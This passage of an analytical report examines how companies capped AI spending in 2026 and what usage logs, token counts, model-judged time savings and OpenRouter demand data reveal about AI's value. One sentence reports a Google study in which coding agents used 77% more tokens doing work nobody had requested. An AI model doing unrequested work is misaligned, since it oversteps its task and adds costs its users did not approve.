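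Charging for each token also exposes badly designed software. *AI inflation spike* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) describes banks that built AI tools quickly without worrying about running costs, which the model developers largely bore. A tool that calls a model five times where one call would do now costs the bank more each time somebody uses it. Capital One has assigned engineers to look for this kind of waste.

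GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, on 1 June. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session lasting hours could cost a user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. It kept its seat prices but replaced its allowance of requests with credits that users spend according to the tokens they consume. Previously, users who ran out could continue with a cheaper model. Now they have to stop unless their employer buys more credits.

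GitHub softened the change for existing business customers until the end of August. A $39 Enterprise seat came with $70 of credits a month over the summer and $39 after that. A company with 1,000 seats whose staff used all $70 per seat would have paid $39,000 in August. In September it would have paid $70,000 for the same work on the same models, a rise of 79%.

Anthropic's existing customers move to the new plan only when they renew, so a company that signed a one-year contract in March 2026 won't move until March 2027. A spending limit set months after a price change may therefore still be a response to it.

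### Who set limits

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April that the company had already used up its entire 2026 AI budget. In June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. The cap covers only agentic tools, such as Cursor and Claude Code, and employees can ask permission to exceed it.

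Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the company's AI usage figures with more useful features for customers. He thought the connection might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) also reports that Uber planned to slow hiring because of the benefits of using AI internally.

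The cap is still generous. Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. If an engineer's work is worth roughly what the engineer is paid, a productivity gain of about 11% would cover that cost.

404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked messages, emails and dashboards to describe cutbacks at several companies. The bank Citi was trying to rein in AI use as costs rose, Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, and companies including Atlassian were restricting use or urging staff to choose less powerful models. Some companies had cut off certain models to save tokens. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

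AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot in June, according to Bratton and Holmes in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives*. At about the same time, Meta was limiting what staff spent on services from Anthropic and other companies. Walmart had capped use of an agent it built, according to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026).

In December 2025 Microsoft gave Claude Code to thousands of employees in the division responsible for Windows and Office. Less than six months later it began cancelling most of those licences and told the engineers to move to GitHub's Copilot CLI, a rival coding tool, by 30 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft reduces its reliance on Claude* describes Claude Code as popular with the engineers and attributes the cancellations to the cost of their heavy use. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate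 America* (2026), citing The Verge, also gives cost as part of the reason.

According to Moore's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (2026), Microsoft introduced further limits on token use in August. In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Citing that report, 鲍 (Bao) writes in *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* that Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for its own staff and had since cut that budget by more than a third, and that the number of Meta employees using Claude Code had fallen from about 60,000 to about 30,000.

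Microsoft's cloud and AI group also lowered its monthly limit per employee from $100,000 to around $10,000, according to *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI* in the news digest BriefTea. If the $10,000 figure is right, the new limit is still more than six times Uber's cap for a single tool.

Some of the most dramatic stories deserve caution. Axios quotes a consultant who said a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. That amount, from one unnamed customer, would equal about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

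At least one company cut other costs instead of its AI spending. The German software company SAP suspended most travel and hiring because of AI's rising cost, with exceptions only for travel and hires related to AI, according to 404 Media's *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring*. A list of companies that capped AI use leaves out cases like this.

### How to interpret a cut

A company can cut its AI spending for at least six reasons, and only the first is direct evidence that the tools don't work well enough.

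| Cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Poor results | Staff had been giving up the tool before the cut, or the company returned the work to people |
| A price rise | The same work cost more shortly before the cut, and use recovers if the price falls |
| A fixed annual budget | The limit arrived when the money ran out, and the company loosens it in the next budget year |
| Wasteful use | Token use drops sharply but staff finish as much work as before |
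| A cheaper substitute | Spending falls while the number of tasks done with AI holds steady or grows |
| A supplier that became a rival | The company cuts one supplier and moves staff to its own product |

AT&T cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 56% by sending employees' queries to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026). At that saving, it could have run more than twice as many of those tasks for the same money. Schneider Electric's chief AI officer, Philippe Rambach, told Fortune in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) that the company often finds relatively cheap models good enough for the systems it builds.

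The best-supported explanation for Uber's overrun is that its fixed budget was far too small. A company that spends its annual budget in four months is spending three times as much per month as it planned. Such mistakes were easy to make because spending was growing so quickly. Ramp found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold in the year to January 2026, or about 24% a month. If that growth continued, a company that budgeted for every month of 2026 to cost the same as January would use up its annual budget in early July, however much it gained from the tools.

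Anthropic's new billing probably didn't cause Uber's overrun, since it became public only in April and reached existing customers at renewal. Waste may have contributed. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026) reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools and that agents produced around 10% of its code, but neither figure shows how much of the use was worthwhile. Given Macdonald's doubts, poor results are also possible, although a company that was sure the tools had failed would be unlikely to let each engineer spend $18,000 a year on each one. A large increase in Uber's 2027 budget for the tools would suggest that the company had simply planned badly, while a budget below its 2026 spending would suggest disappointment, unless prices had fallen by as much.

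The companies in 404 Media's report that cut off particular models may have been responding to price rather than to poor results. AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* reports that on GitHub Copilot, output from GPT-5.5 cost 24 times as much per token as output from the small GPT-5.4 nano. If a task costs 10 cents on the small model and uses the same number of tokens on the large one, the large model has to add at least $2.30 of value to be worth choosing. On routine work, the large model could be much better and still not be worth the extra money.

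A company that cuts off an expensive model can learn what the model was worth by watching how work changes. If staff finish as much work with cheaper models, the company was overpaying. If work slows and the company restores access for harder tasks, the expensive model was worth its price at least some of the time.

Microsoft's cut is the hardest to interpret because several causes coincided. Claude Code was expensive, it competed with a product that Microsoft sells, and the 30 June deadline was the last day of Microsoft's financial year. Poor results are the least likely explanation if the engineers liked the tool as much as the Jerusalem Post's account suggests. They could also still use Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI, so the cancelled licences overstate how far they gave up Claude. Records of which model they chose there would be better evidence. If most kept choosing Claude, Microsoft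 was rejecting a rival's product and its price, but its engineers still valued the model.

Meta's case is similar. It laid off about 10% of its roughly 78,000 employees in the spring. Even if everyone laid off had used Claude Code, the layoffs would explain only about a quarter of the fall in Claude Code users at Meta. Meanwhile, more than 30,000 employees were using MetaCode, a coding assistant Meta built for internal use, and over 6,000 were using Muse Code, which Meta plans to sell as a competitor to Claude Code. Some employees probably use more than one tool, but the numbers fit a switch to Meta's own tools better than a drop in AI use.

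Bao reports that Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 for each of the 30,000 remaining users. That is more than double Uber's monthly cap for one tool. If the users who left were mostly light users, Meta's spending would have fallen by much less than half.

These two cuts matter less to Anthropic than they may appear to. Its IPO filing disclosed that two unnamed customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue, and many observers assumed they were Meta and Microsoft. But at that rate of spending, Meta's staff would spend about $345 million on Claude Code in a quarter, and Microsoft's original budget comes to about $250 million. Together that is only 3.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If Meta and Microsoft are the two customers, most of that 25% must come from something other than their own staff's use of Claude, such as Microsoft's sales of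 Anthropic's models to outside customers. Those sales were still growing, according to Bao.

Surveys of cuts add little to these cases. In October 2026 Cloudera, which sells data and AI software, reported that 89% of organisations had "scaled back or been forced to redesign AI plans" because of token costs that year (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*). The article's headline mentions only the scaling back, but the 89% could also include a company that moved its routine work to a cheaper model and then doubled its use of AI.

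## Usage logs: what people do with AI and how much time it saves

An AI provider logs the time, account, model and number of tokens for each request, and it usually has the text of the conversation too. These records show far more about customers' work than invoices do. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish studies based on them, and Google published its first in July 2026.

### How providers classify conversations

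Providers have AI models read and sort the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy and partly because there are too many for people to read. For *Economic primitives*, a report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions covered how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the user wanted the result for work, study or private life. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and publishes the totals.

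When Claude answers the question about success, it is judging its own work. Outsiders can't easily check its judgments because they don't see the conversations. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of how people use Claude, but it collected the data itself and gave the groups only aggregate results.

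The sorting seems to reflect real activity. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 Economic Index that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

### What people use Claude and ChatGPT for

The June edition covers conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general tasks, and gives details that payment records don't contain. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses or summaries (6%).

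Usage logs are better evidence of what tasks people do with AI than of who those people are. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their logs, 23% had management jobs, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Managers were evidently using Claude for other things, such as writing, so a low share of management tasks doesn't mean that managers find AI useless.

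OpenAI's public data cover only individual ChatGPT plans, not accounts that companies buy for their staff. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. In *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, Rijo (2026) reports that making decisions accounts for 21.6% of Americans' work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work use in a year.

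An activity's share of requests can fall while the number of requests for it grows. If total requests doubled while writing dropped from 34% to 21% of them, people would still have made about 24% more writing requests. Coding has also moved to other products, so someone who looked only at ChatGPT might wrongly think programmers were losing interest in AI. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

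### How much of the task people hand over

Estimates of how often people delegate whole tasks to AI vary widely. In November 2025, people handed the task over in 45% of Claude conversations and worked through it with Claude in 52%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Google's study put automation at work below 10%, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグルがGeminiの1500万件データを分析、職場での自動化は10パーセント未満と判明* (2026). *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the study used 15 million conversations from the Gemini app, Google Search's AI mode and companies' own software. Gemini's users may delegate less, but Anthropic and Google may also define automation differently, so comparing one provider's reports over time is safer than comparing providers.

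The product also affects how much people delegate. The June Economic Index rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and finds it 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remains when both run on Sonnet, a mid-range model. So switching products can lead people to delegate more even if the model's capability hasn't changed.

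Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This is good evidence that people have begun to trust Codex with bigger jobs, but weaker evidence that Codex finishes them, because the estimate is based on the size of the request rather than the work completed. OpenAI had an interest in the result. Two of the university economists on the paper were its paid contractors, and its finance chief was one of the reviewers.

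Heavy use of AI for a task doesn't show that the task is important. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of those in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

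### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

Many usage figures count tokens, but the number a task takes depends heavily on how the model goes about it.

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test. At each step it sends the model everything from the previous steps again, along with whatever is new. If each step adds t tokens, a task of n steps processes:

**total tokens = t × n × (n + 1) / 2**

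Suppose a company tries two models on the same bug. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the model rereads all the earlier ones. The better model needs 10 steps and processes 55,000 tokens in total, while the worse one tries a few wrong ideas first, needs 20 steps and processes 210,000. Both fixes work, but the company's logs show nearly four times as much AI use with the worse model.

Wilksch found something similar when comparing real models in a personal test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models finished in the fewest turns and cost less in total than Gemini Flash, a lighter model from Google. Those models are old now, but a model that needs fewer turns can still cost less overall.

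Longer reasoning and repeated attempts after failure can also inflate the token count. *Observations on AI agent token consumption* describes a Stanford paper in which four runs of one model on one task could differ up to thirtyfold in token cost, though the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Blake (2026), in *Google's $200 Billion AI Bet Faces Agent Efficiency Gap*, reports a Google study in which coding agents used 77% more tokens when they did work nobody had requested.

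Providers charge less for text that agents resend, known as cached tokens, so token counts are a poor guide to spending as well. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached tokens made up just under 90% of the tokens agents used on its service in September, and model output about 1%. Agents used seven times as many tokens as people did. At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, a million typical agent tokens cost about $0.51, while a million tokens from people cost roughly $2.30 to $3.00 because a larger share of them is new text. At those prices, the agents' total bill would have been only about 1.2 to 1.6 times the people's.

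Token counts still give some information about value. Anthropic finds that work conversations matched to better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. Marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many as editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens. Because the relationship has such large exceptions, growth in tokens is weak evidence of growth in useful work. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Output tokens leave out repeated context, so something substantial did change, but the increase doesn't show that the researcher did 50 times as much research.

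### Whether agents work without people

AI use at Ramp's customers drops on Sundays, and Kharazian and Stevens concluded from this in November 2026 that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. They argue that if agents were writing software around the clock, use would be spread more evenly over the week and the weekend share would be rising. Instead, Sunday's share of tokens fell to 6.3%.

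Ramp's data rule out most business AI use being continuous, but a sizeable minority could be. Agents running around the clock would use one seventh, or 14.3%, of their tokens on Sundays, compared with the 6.3% in Ramp's data. If all other use stopped on Sundays, such agents could account for at most 44% of all tokens (6.3 / 14.3). If other use had a Sunday share of 5%, they would account for about 14%.

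The fall in Sunday's share of weekly tokens is weaker evidence against autonomous use than the share's low level. If total weekly tokens tripled while Sunday's share fell from 9.8% to 6.3%, Sunday use would still have almost doubled. Autonomous use could therefore have grown quickly while office-hours use grew faster.

Some autonomous agents, such as those that answer customers' questions or process invoices, would also do less work on Sundays if fewer customers wrote and fewer invoices arrived. Data on which days people use AI also don't show how closely an employee supervises an agent after starting it. An agent that works alone for six hours on a Tuesday looks the same in these data as one whose user approves every step.

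Evidence from inside Anthropic casts more doubt on the claim that people supervise the work than on the claim that they start it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it shows that people can start nearly all the work without closely supervising it.

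Ramp also gauges agent use by the share of tokens that are cached. In a 2 November note, it reported that this share was less than half as large for Google as for its peers, and concluded that Google lags in agentic use.

Caching depends on the provider's engineering as well as the customer's work. On OpenRouter, the median provider cached 44% of the text that agents sent in January and 85% in September, so a company whose agents did the same work all year could have seen its cached share nearly double. Wilksch found that Google's automatic caching often failed, which might explain Google's low share even if its customers use plenty of agents. But OpenRouter's figures count against this explanation. Google cached between 65% and 80% of agents' text there in January, about the same as Anthropic, and by September only a few small providers were below 70%. Ramp's reading of the gap is therefore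 plausible, unless caching works much less well when its customers connect directly to Google than it does through OpenRouter.

The share of cached tokens can also be high under close human control, because a programmer who approves every step of an agent's work still generates cached tokens. This is how most tokens can come from agents while most use still follows the working week.

### Estimating hours saved from transcripts

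To measure value from usage logs, researchers have asked AI models to estimate how long the logged work would have taken without AI. This is an example of the model-as-judge method, which uses a model instead of a person to score or estimate something.

In the largest such study, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans. Claude read each one and estimated how long a professional would have needed alone and how long the user took with Claude's help. The saving is:

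**time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)**

The average task would have taken an estimated 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%, to roughly 17 minutes. The estimated time saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates in two ways. Rewording the question barely changed the ranking of the estimates, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The researchers then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real software tasks whose completion times had been recorded. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, because the developers knew the code and Claude hadn't seen it. But rank correlation measures only order, so it would be the same if Claude had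 doubled every estimate. Anthropic did find that Claude tended to overestimate.

The bigger omission is the time people spend outside the conversation, where Anthropic acknowledges it can't see them checking or rewriting Claude's answers. The table shows how much this could matter for the average task.

| Assumption | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | 84 minutes | 17 minutes | 80% |
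| Plus 20 minutes of checking outside the chat | 84 minutes | 37 minutes | 56% |
| Claude's estimate of the time without AI is double the truth | 42 minutes | 17 minutes | 60% |
| Both | 42 minutes | 37 minutes | 12% |

The 20 minutes and the doubling are hypothetical, but neither is absurd. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have generally found savings smaller than 80%, though those trials used older models.

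Anthropic also calculated that today's AI could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity growth if it spread through the whole economy over ten years. To get this figure, Anthropic weighted the logarithm of each task's speed-up by the task's share of the national wage bill. If the true time saving were 56% on every task instead of 80%, the figure would fall to about 0.9%. Anthropic held AI capability fixed at its level when the sample was taken, so better models would raise the figure.

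### Savings on work that nobody would have done

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied the same idea to its own staff, hoping to find a cheaper substitute for randomised trials. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical employees generated in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The estimates gave no credit for failed attempts or time spent setting up agents. METR measured the employees' time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

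The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times across employees. The author calls these figures a "soft upper bound" and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The judge's estimates had been compared with only 34 human ones. They were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The method also misses any ten minutes in which an engineer reads code without typing to Claude. And the employees didn't use Claude Code all day, which lowers the overall gain. If someone works four times as fast for four hours and at normal speed for another four, the overall gain is 2.5 times.

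The employee with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents at once may be a real advantage that a trial would not measure if its developers handled one task at a time. But the extra agents may also have been doing less important work.

When AI makes tasks easier, people start doing some they would previously have skipped. METR's author calls these "Cadillac tasks". One employee judged that 3.5 of eight completed tasks would not have been done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time the employee's tasks would have taken without AI.

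Suppose an engineer uses Claude to build an internal dashboard in half an hour, and the judge estimates that it would have taken three hours by hand, for an estimated saving of two and a half hours. But the engineer wouldn't have spent three hours on it, so it was worth less than three hours of work. If the engineer chose sensibly, it was worth at least the half hour it took. The gain is therefore between zero and two and a half hours, and the transcript doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range.

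People also use AI for tasks outside their own occupations, and OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that only some of these tasks become a regular part of their work. Repeated use is better evidence of value than a large estimated time saving on a single task, because a lawyer who writes one small program with AI may just be curious, while one who does it every week probably finds it worthwhile.

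### Whether anyone used the result

A transcript doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing. METR told its judge to treat a user who moved on to a new subject without complaint as satisfied. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a user who hasn't noticed a mistake also moves on without complaint. Unlike a payment record, a log can show that a lawyer spent 13 rounds drafting a contract, but it can't show whether the lawyer sent the contract or whether it contained an error.

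Linking logs to records of finished work would fill part of this gap. For one METR employee, the number of lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates, so the estimates had some connection to output. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that they produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted new AI tools. The sales figures are the least convincing, because demand for Claude was growing so fast that salespeople would probably have closed more deals anyway. The contract counts are better evidence, but they don't show how many contracts contained mistakes.

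## Which models buyers choose when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of AI models. Once programmers have connected their software to it, they can switch from one company's model to another's by editing a single line. Customers pay the model developer's posted price per token plus a small fee. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and comparing these counts with benchmark scores is the most direct test available of whether better scores bring more sales.

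OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build software. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, and technology for another fifth. OpenRouter's data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and AI developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but it still mostly attracts buyers who want to be able to switch.

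### Buying from several developers

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, a period with three major releases. It found that buyers took up each new model quickly and that its use levelled off within a few weeks. The releases had different effects on existing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of rival models from OpenAI and DeepSeek didn't visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the models Fradkin compared them with lost much use, which suggests that the new models mostly attracted new work. These are only three cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first.

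The same applications also used several models at once. In two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, although Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, a stronger brand, or better integration with the coding tools.

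Using several models had become routine by 2026. Vercel, a software hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

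A company that pays for an Anthropic model to fix difficult bugs and a DeepSeek model to sort emails has chosen a model that suits each task at its price, rather than decided which developer has the better model. Market share is the sum of many such choices, so a model can lead the market because it is the best at hard tasks or because it is cheap enough for easy ones.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 100 trillion tokens to measure how long users stay with a model. It grouped people by the month they first used a model and counted how many used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups.

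The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect. They think some users had a job no earlier model could do and stayed with the first model that could. If so, an unusually loyal first group of users is a sign, independent of benchmarks, of a real jump in capability. But people who try a model in its first month may be more serious users than those who come later. Newer alternatives also appeared sooner after later users started.

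Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in one of the main conclusions, that no single model meets every need, because a company that needs only one model has less reason to use a marketplace. Outsiders can check the published token counts, but not the records of individual users behind the retention figures.

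Aubakirova and colleagues also compared models' prices with their use and found almost no relationship. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. The researchers concluded that buyers aren't very sensitive to price, but that doesn't follow, because better models tend to cost more. If buyers dislike high prices but like capable models, the two effects can cancel out and make price and use look unrelated. Separating them requires a measure of each model's capability.

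### A demand equation for AI models

Zhang and colleagues make that separation. They rebuilt weekly sales from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages and matched them to prices and test results from Artificial Analysis. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a model as it was on its release date, so its capability never changes.

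The researchers measured capability with a method that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives each version the single score that best fits all its results. Scores are in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread in capability among models on sale. The best models improve by about one standard deviation a year.

The researchers then estimated this equation for each version in each week:

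**ln(share) − ln(outside share) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + controls**

Share is the version's share of all tokens on OpenRouter. The outside share consists of free models, minor models and those without matching benchmark results. The controls include speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and separate terms for each developer and each week. Natural logarithms turn ratios into differences, so for two versions with the same controls, the equation becomes:

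**share of A / share of B = e^(θ × capability gap) × (price of A / price of B)^(−λ)**

The main estimate of θ (theta) is 2.74, so at equal prices, a version that is one standard deviation more capable sells about fifteen times as many tokens (e^2.74). The estimate of λ (lambda) is 0.69. This is roughly a price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. A version that costs twice as much sells 38% fewer tokens (2^−0.69 ≈ 0.62), but spending on it is 24% higher because each token costs twice as much.

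Together, the two numbers imply that a version costing twice as much as an otherwise similar one sells just as many tokens if it is 0.17 standard deviations more capable (0.48 / 2.74). The best models improve by that much in about two months.

Benchmark scores strongly predict which models these buyers choose. But because the equation has a separate term for each developer, θ mostly comes from comparing a developer's own versions with one another. It shows that Anthropic's better models outsell its weaker ones, but not that a better model from Google will outsell one from Anthropic, and in the case of Fradkin's coding tools it didn't.

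The results for separate uses make it less likely that buyers are choosing whichever model leads the benchmark rankings without noticing any difference in their own work.

| Use | θ | Effect of one standard deviation of capability on share | Weeks for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 21 times | 9 |
| Role-play | 2.23 | 9 times | 29 |
| Finance | 2.20 | 9 times | 19 |
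| Technology | 2.06 | 8 times | 14 |
| Legal | 1.51 | 4.5 times | 22 |
| Trivia | 0.54 | 1.7 times | 37 |

Capability affects buyers' choice of model far more for programming than for trivia, where the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. In programming, a weak model fails more often and each failure does more harm. The difference suggests that buyers aren't just following general rankings, since capability would then matter about equally for both uses. The comparison isn't conclusive, because programmers might also pay more attention to rankings than other people do.

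The θ values in the table come from April 2024 to May 2025. Data up to October 2026 show the same general pattern but lower values, 1.93 for programming and 0.03 for trivia. Part of the drop is an artefact of the later records, which list only the 50 most-used models for each use. But θ for the whole marketplace also fell, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, as buyers concentrated on a few leading models of similar capability.

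### How reliable the estimates are

The estimate of θ holds up well. Letting each developer's popularity vary from quarter to quarter changed it by 5%. Measuring capability only with tests of knowledge lowered it by 10%, and using only tests of agents lowered it by 30%, about as expected from fewer and noisier tests. Using Epoch AI's index, which a different organisation builds from different benchmarks, gave an estimate within 11% of the original.

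The effect on sales is still uncertain, because small differences in θ produce large differences in the sales ratio. The standard error of 0.37 gives θ a 95% range of about 2.0 to 3.5, so one standard deviation of capability could multiply sales by 7 to 32.

The checks also can't remove the effect of qualities that improve along with benchmark scores, such as reliability or skill in using software tools. A developer's most capable version is usually one of its newest, so θ may include some buyers' habit of switching to the latest release. It is safest to read θ as the effect of a model being better overall, with its benchmark score as one sign of that.

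The estimate of λ is much weaker. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, buyers will seem not to mind high prices when they are paying for those advantages. Economists usually correct for this with an instrument, something that changes prices without changing quality. Zhang and colleagues tried two instruments, but neither worked.

The first instrument was DeepSeek's release of two very cheap models around January 2025, which might have forced other developers to cut their prices, but those prices hardly moved. When the researchers repeated the calculation for other eight-week periods with no such event, they got similar values of λ, mostly between 0.49 and 0.85, and the value for the DeepSeek period was in the middle of them. The calculation was therefore measuring ordinary price differences between models, not the effect of a price shock. The second instrument was the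 cost of running models of a similar size. It helped explain why one model costs more than another, but not why a particular model's price changes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat 0.69 as a description of how sales vary with price across models, and don't claim it predicts what would happen if a developer changed a price. There is also good reason to think it is too low, because developers would already have raised their prices if doubling them brought in 24% more revenue while selling 38% fewer tokens. Estimating λ from developers' profit margins gives a value between 1.4 and 1.9. The few price changes in the data give 0.87, with a wide margin of error.

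### Why old models lose share

A trained model doesn't wear out. A version from 2024 answers a question today just as it did on its release date. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the median leading version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% left. (They count a version as leading if it was in the top tenth for capability when it arrived, and they start the clock in its fourth week.)

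Prices explain almost none of the decline, because developers rarely change a version's price after release. The researchers used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed as a fixed reference point, and assumed that these versions lost share because buyers had better alternatives. By this method, newer versions from rival developers took about 84% of the share that a leading version lost in its first year, and newer versions from the same developer took 14%.

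Those proportions depend on the assumptions and definitions used. If customers see a developer's models as closer substitutes for one another than for rivals' models, the developer's own newer versions take about a third. A stricter reference point, using only versions at least a year old, reduces the rivals' share to 53%, although few such versions existed in the early data. A different definition of a leading version puts the rivals' share at 68%. "Roughly four fifths" is a fair summary of that share, but the true figure could easily be two thirds.

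Individual versions can also differ greatly from the average. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. Four weeks after Anthropic released the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only about a quarter of that share was left. Several rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, but Fradkin saw users switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no matching move to other developers.

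A model version can lose market share without losing customers if the market is growing. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so a version could keep just a twelfth of its share and still earn as much as before. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. Much of rivals' gain was therefore new business, which fits Fradkin's finding that new models can add to the market without visibly shrinking others. However, OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers. If its revenue had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

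The demand equation predicts this decline fairly well:

**yearly fall in ln(share) = θ × (1 − the version's own share) × yearly growth in capability at the frontier**

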